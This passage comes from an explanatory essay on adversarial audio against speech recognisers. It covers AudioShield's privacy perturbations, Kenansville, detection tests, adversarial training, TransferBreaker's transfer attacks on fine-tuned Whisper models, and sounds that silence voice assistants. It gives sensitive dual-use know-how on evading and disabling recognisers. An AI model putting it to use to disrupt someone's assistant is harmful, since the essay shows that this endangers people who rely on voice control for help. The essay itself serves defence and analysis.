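where the loudest possible sample has |x| = 1. This had no effect on the prefix. The formula suggests why: a sample at 0.5% of full scale, the loudest that this prefix contained, becomes almost 15% of full scale. Mu-law compression deliberately preserves faint sounds, so it preserves a faint perturbation too. Skype's and MP3's compression discard more, and they did weaken some other perturbations.

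An eavesdropper who knows that a caller uses AudioShield can tailor a countermeasure to it. Jin and colleagues tried to remove the perturbation by passing the altered speech through AudioShield's own autoencoder again. In two variants, they also averaged neighbouring numbers in the encoder's output or added random noise to it. All three attempts failed, with word error rates between 101% and 106%. They reported that people couldn't understand the rebuilt speech either, and they suspect that the encoder can't represent the altered speech accurately.

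A determined eavesdropper could do better by training a recogniser on speech altered by AudioShield. The code is public, so the eavesdropper could run it on thousands of hours of speech that already have correct transcripts, using perturbations for many different phrases. The recogniser would then learn to transcribe altered speech. Jin and colleagues report no test of this, which leaves a serious gap in the case for relying on AudioShield. Training on altered recordings did reduce the errors that Neural Voice Camouflage caused.

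### Looking for signs of tampering

An eavesdropper who can't undo a perturbation may still be able to detect it. The temporal-dependency test transcribes the first part of a clip, transcribes the whole clip, and compares the first transcript with the matching part of the second. For ordinary speech, the two agree closely. An attack that forces a recogniser to output a chosen sentence usually depends on the whole clip, so cutting the clip disrupts the attack and the transcripts differ.

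Researchers score such a test by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered clip as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The test's inventors had reported 0.936 on earlier attacks. Abdullah and colleagues applied it to 534 ordinary sentences and 266 altered with Kenansville, an attack that removes faint components of the speech. The test scored 0.527 when they used Google's recogniser and the first half of each clip.

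Kenansville probably escapes detection because it damages each stretch of speech separately. A word that comes out wrong in the half clip tends to come out wrong in the same way in the full one, so the two transcripts still match. The researchers left out the fifth of altered sentences for which Google returned no text. The test would have classified these as normal, since two empty transcripts match.

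AudioShield did less well. Jin and colleagues varied how much of the clip the test transcribed first:

| Method | First quarter | First half | First three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Zong and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| AdvDDoS | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| AudioShield | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| AudioShield with its weakest perturbation | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

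The paper first says that lower scores mean easier detection, then contradicts this by treating AudioShield's low scores as a strength. The second reading is the usual one. Even so, the paper is too generous when it calls AudioShield's resilience "excellent", because 0.88 is far from chance and no different from the scores of two older methods. Weakening the perturbation makes detection harder but protects fewer clips.

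A score of 0.88 would still mean many false alarms for an eavesdropper with millions of calls. If the suspicion scores of altered and clean clips follow bell curves of equal width, the eavesdropper could catch about 80% of altered clips while wrongly flagging about 20% of clean ones. Testing one clip from each of a million calls, of which 100 were altered, would produce about 80 correct alarms and 200,000 false ones. But a call contains many clips, and combining their scores would separate altered calls from clean ones much better. A test that is mediocre on three seconds of speech could therefore be good on a ten-minute call, unless something like a bad line makes all the clips in an ordinary call look suspicious.

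Comparing several recognisers could be even more revealing. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of defences that vary either the recogniser or the input and look for disagreement. Two good recognisers produce nearly the same text from clear speech. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that different recognisers turn the same AudioShield clip into different wrong texts, which often make no sense, and that this could alert an eavesdropper. Even an attack that succeeds against every recogniser can therefore show the eavesdropper which calls someone wanted to hide, so that a human can listen to them.

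Detection solves less of the problem for a voice assistant. Wang and colleagues describe liveness detection, which tries to tell a loudspeaker from a human voice, for example by comparing the sound at several microphones. It can block a fake command, but they point out that it struggles to recover a real command masked by an attacker's sound. If the assistant rejects the mixed sound, the real command still fails, which is what an attacker trying to disable the assistant wants. Detection helps against this kind of attack mainly if the device tells its owner that something is interfering.

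Manufacturers can also limit how many test recordings an outsider may submit. Wang and colleagues say that estimating a good perturbation from such recordings takes at least 1,000 queries, which a service could notice or block. The limit would not stop Kenansville, which needs at most 15 queries, or any attack that someone computes on their own model.

### Training on altered speech

In adversarial training, the developer alters some of the training recordings and teaches the recogniser to output the correct text anyway. Abdullah and colleagues tried this against Kenansville with small models that recognised ten keywords. They removed every frequency component weaker than a set share of the strongest one, trained a separate model for each setting, and checked how well it still understood unaltered speech:

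| Components removed during training | Accuracy on unaltered speech |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Weaker than 2% of the strongest | 78.6% |
| Weaker than 4% | 70.2% |
| Weaker than 8% | 57.2% |
| Weaker than 16% | 47.4% |
| Weaker than 32% | 37.8% |

The training made the models less sensitive to the attack, but even the mildest training added more than six errors for every hundred ordinary words. Abdullah and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and warn against drawing trends from it, but it is still relevant to voice assistants because a wake-word detector is also a small keyword model. If training added errors at a similar rate in wake-word detectors, owners would have to repeat themselves every day for protection against an attack most of them will never face.

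Varied training data may give some of the same protection with fewer drawbacks. Google's telephone model, the hardest to fool with Kenansville, was trained on noisy calls, which Abdullah and colleagues describe as a rudimentary form of adversarial training. Recognisers built since then have been trained on far more varied recordings, which probably explains part of their greater tolerance of noise.

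### Attacks that start from a public model

A company that needs a recogniser for Polish, for example, usually takes a public model such as Whisper and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the company's own recordings. It then keeps the new version private and may assume that attackers can't compute adversarial audio for a model they can't see.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, showed that this assumption is unsafe. They computed a perturbation for each clip on the public model, then passed the altered clip to a fine-tuned version. They limited each sample of the perturbation to about 4.5% of the speech's root-mean-square amplitude, a kind of average loudness. Across four public models and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), the attack raised the fine-tuned versions' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. They report that the weakness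 persists after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

The muting prefixes had failed to transfer between Whisper models. However, Nafez and colleagues counted any transcription errors as a success, not just empty transcripts, and each fine-tuned model had started as an exact copy of the model they attacked.

Their defence, also called TransferBreaker, starts from what the attacker is likely to do. Let x be a clip, y its correct transcript, L_b the error of the public model and L_t the error of the private one. The attacker looks for

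δ_base = the perturbation δ that maximises L_b(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Because the public model is available to everyone, the defender can compute the same perturbation and train the private model to minimise L_t(x + δ_base, y). Standard adversarial training instead searches for the perturbation that most increases the private model's loss, and repeats this search as the model changes.

A calculation for small perturbations shows the difference. Standard training approximately minimises

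L_t(x, y) + ε · ‖∇L_t(x, y)‖

where ∇L_t describes how the error responds to a change in each sample of the sound. The second term penalises sensitivity to the worst possible change, whatever its direction. Training on the public model's perturbations approximately minimises

L_t(x, y) + ε · ⟨∇L_t(x, y), u_b(x)⟩

where u_b(x) is the direction of change that hurts the public model most. The second term now measures the response in that one direction only. The model has less to learn, so it can give up less of its ordinary accuracy.

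The full method has two more ingredients. Half of the training perturbations are hybrids: their computation begins by following the public model's weaknesses and gradually shifts to the private model's own. A further term compares the models' internal representations of the speech, h_t for the private model and h_b for the unchanged public one. Training minimises

L_t(x, y) + 4 · L_t(x + δ, y) + 2.5 · (1/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

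where d is the number of values in the representation. The last term is small when altered speech looks the same inside the private model as clean speech does inside the public one.

These are the average word error rates over all twelve combinations of model and language:

| Training | Clean speech | Attack computed on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
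| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

The defence is a large improvement. Under attack, the average character error rate was 9%, so a reader could follow most of the text. On clean speech, the defence added 2.5 wrong words per hundred, fewer than standard adversarial training did.

An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker can do more damage. Nafez and colleagues simulated one who applied the same training to the public model with different data, then computed perturbations on the resulting copy. In Polish and Portuguese, on three of the models, this produced word error rates between 37% and 49%, with an average of 43%, compared with 24% for the simpler attack on the same models. When standard adversarial training replaced TransferBreaker's hybrid perturbations and representation term, the rate was 45% for the informed attacker and 29% for the simpler attack. Those two components therefore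 helped mainly against the simpler attack and hardly at all against the informed attacker.

All of these attacks altered digital files and used a separate perturbation for each known sentence. A bystander with a loudspeaker can't do that, and a caller's software would struggle to do it live. The main experiments are therefore weak evidence of how TransferBreaker would handle a universal perturbation in a room, or speech altered by AudioShield. They do show that a company can remove much of a known weakness without rebuilding its recogniser, so a speaker who relies on that weakness could lose much of their protection.

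### When a voice assistant stops responding

When a voice assistant stops responding, many owners can walk to the light switch instead. Someone with limited use of their hands may depend on the assistant to open a door, control the heating or phone a carer. Someone who has fallen may have no other way to call for help. A blind person may not see the indicator light that shows whether the device has heard them.

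Jin and colleagues consider the risk that someone could record speech altered by AudioShield and play it to disrupt other people's devices. They argue that the harm would not be severe, because the recording can't make a device carry out a chosen command. A burglar therefore couldn't use it to unlock a door, but Jin and colleagues underestimate the danger to someone who has fallen and whose device doesn't respond to a call for help. They also say that users must ask for permission and promise not to misuse the software, yet they have published the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it without asking.

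The evidence that sounds can disable voice assistants comes from researchers' experiments, which don't show how often anyone has used such a sound against a stranger's assistant. Incident reports would also be an unreliable guide. Assistants often fail to wake for ordinary reasons, so a victim would probably blame the device, an accent or the television, and the manufacturer would receive no recording of a wake word that its detector had missed. Jin and colleagues state that nobody had used earlier audio adversarial examples to protect the privacy of speech, because the examples took too long to compute, transferred poorly or sounded bad. They cite no survey for this, and anyone who had succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

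Since the worst outcome is a failure that nobody notices, a warning could help more than a slightly better detector. A device could regularly use software to mix a stored recording of its wake word with the sound in the room, then check whether its detector still responds. If the detector failed several times in a row, the device could flash a light, vibrate a wristband or notify a carer. The same check would also detect failures caused by a loud party or a broken microphone. The warning would need careful testing, because people would learn to ignore it if false alarms were frequent.

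Several microphones can help a device focus on sound from the user's direction and suppress sound from elsewhere. This should work best when the user and the attacker's loudspeaker are in very different directions from the device, and poorly when they are in the same direction or echoes arrive from all sides. Several microphones don't guarantee protection. Amazon's Echo speakers already had them in 2019, and the guitar music still stopped an Echo from waking.

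Manufacturers can also change the wake-word detector more often, since rare updates helped make it a target. An attacker would then have to retest the music and perhaps compute a new sound, although the same music might still work. Using different detectors on different devices would limit how many homes one sound could affect. However, updates can introduce new faults, and a household that depends on its assistant needs each version to be reliable from the start.

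The most dependable protection is a control that doesn't use speech. A button, a switch operated by breath or head movement, or a pendant alarm works whatever is playing in the room. Voice control should never be the only way to get help in an emergency. A fall detector can also call for help when the person can't speak, which better speech recognition could not do.

### How long a disguised call stays disguised

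An eavesdropper can work on a recording for years, whereas a voice assistant has only a few seconds to understand a command. The speaker has to choose a disguise before the call and can't improve it afterwards, but the eavesdropper can wait for better recognisers, study the disguise once its code becomes public, or train a model on it. Three years after Kenansville was published, independent tests found it much weaker than the original tests had.

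Even without waiting, the eavesdropper can run several recognisers and keep the most plausible transcript. If a clip defeats recogniser i with probability p_i and the failures are independent, it defeats all k recognisers with probability

p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k

AudioShield's protection rates on Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba ranged from 78% to 91% for clips of one to five seconds. If the services failed independently, 46% of clips would defeat all four. If every clip that defeated Amazon's service, which had the lowest rate, also defeated the others, the share would be 78%. The true share is probably between these two values, because a clip that defeats one service probably tends to defeat the others too. A conversation contains hundreds of such clips, so an eavesdropper who used all four services would be likely to recover a good part of it. The eavesdropper would still have to pick out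 the correct transcripts, but that is often easy when the wrong ones make no sense.

A person can also listen to the recording. An agency can't have people listen to millions of calls, but it can assign someone to one that becomes important, for example after an arrest. The speaker can't know during a call whether it will matter later.

How long the protection lasts depends heavily on whether the recorder keeps the audio. If a system transcribes a call once and deletes the audio, nobody can later correct the transcript with a better recogniser. If it stores the audio indefinitely, its operator can try again with each new recogniser. Speakers can rarely check which happens. Altered speech is therefore most useful for information that soon loses its value, such as tonight's meeting place, and least useful for information that will still be dangerous in ten years, such as the name of a source.

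Laws and contracts that limit the storage of recordings would help more people than any audio disguise, because they also cover people who don't know they are being recorded. But they protect people only from organisations that obey them, and a dissident may be most concerned about a government that doesn't.

### Encryption, mute switches and on-device processing

Some alternatives stop the eavesdropper from getting usable audio, so the quality of the recogniser no longer matters:

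| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | A tap on the network or a company's server yields no usable speech | Sound on either device, recordings by a participant, and usually who called whom and for how long |
| Hardware mute switch | The device can't record while the switch disconnects its microphone | Other microphones in the room, and everything said while the switch is on |
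| On-device processing | The raw audio doesn't have to leave the device | Stored recordings, transcripts or commands that the device uploads, and spyware on the device |

Encryption can also fail with time. An interceptor can store encrypted calls and read them later if someone steals a key or breaks the cipher. But many calling apps create new keys for each call and delete them afterwards, and the ciphers rely on mathematical problems that experts have studied for decades. There is no comparable reason to expect speech altered today to defeat future recognisers.

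A hardware mute switch is more trustworthy than an on-screen mute button, because software can leave the microphone on after the button is pressed. The switch mutes only one device, though, and a phone lying next to a muted speaker still has its own microphone. Muting also stops the assistant from hearing commands, which is the outage an attacker might want. Someone who relies on the assistant for emergencies needs another way to call for help before muting it for privacy.

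On-device processing keeps the assistant working when the internet connection fails and gives the company fewer recordings to lose or hand over. It does not stop adversarial audio from disrupting the recogniser, and it can make such audio easier to compute, since an attacker may be able to buy the device and extract the model. The device also has less computing power than a data centre, so its maker may have to use a smaller recogniser that copes less well with noise.

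A person could combine these measures by making encrypted calls, using an assistant that processes speech locally, and switching off its microphone during private conversations. None of this is possible on a prison telephone or an ordinary landline.

### Better assistants and better wiretaps

Training that helps a recogniser transcribe a disabled owner's speech through an attacker's noise also helps it transcribe a dissident who added noise on purpose. One of the companies that Jin and colleagues alerted was Amazon, whose transcription service Verus uses to monitor prisoners' calls. If Amazon makes the service more robust, both the prisons and deaf people who rely on its captions benefit.

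Jin and colleagues seem to have felt this tension. They told the companies about a security flaw and, in the same report, asked them to consider that AudioShield protects people's privacy. A company can't easily fix the flaw and preserve that protection in the same recogniser. Open models make this harder still, because an eavesdropper can apply a published defence to a public recogniser without asking anyone. Nafez and colleagues have released TransferBreaker's code, which would work as well for a surveillance company as for a hospital.

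Keeping recognisers fragile would be a poor way to protect dissidents. Accidental noise would still cause errors for everyone, including people whose speech is already hard to recognise. A well-funded agency could also harden its own copy in secret, leaving the public with worse recognisers and the false impression that disguises work.

Some defences help users of voice assistants more than they help eavesdroppers. A stronger wake-word detector helps the owner of a smart speaker but is of almost no use to a telephone eavesdropper, because a wiretap has no wake word. Failure alerts and physical buttons also mainly help the owner. Using several microphones would help someone bugging a room, but not someone tapping a phone line.

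Makers could perhaps also harden the recogniser selectively. TransferBreaker trains a model to resist a particular set of perturbations, and an assistant's maker could concentrate on sounds that a bystander can play through a loudspeaker. Speech altered by a caller's own software differs from these sounds, so it might still defeat the recogniser. However, the two kinds of robustness may not be separable, since training against one disturbance often helps against others. An eavesdropper could also add the missing robustness with further training.
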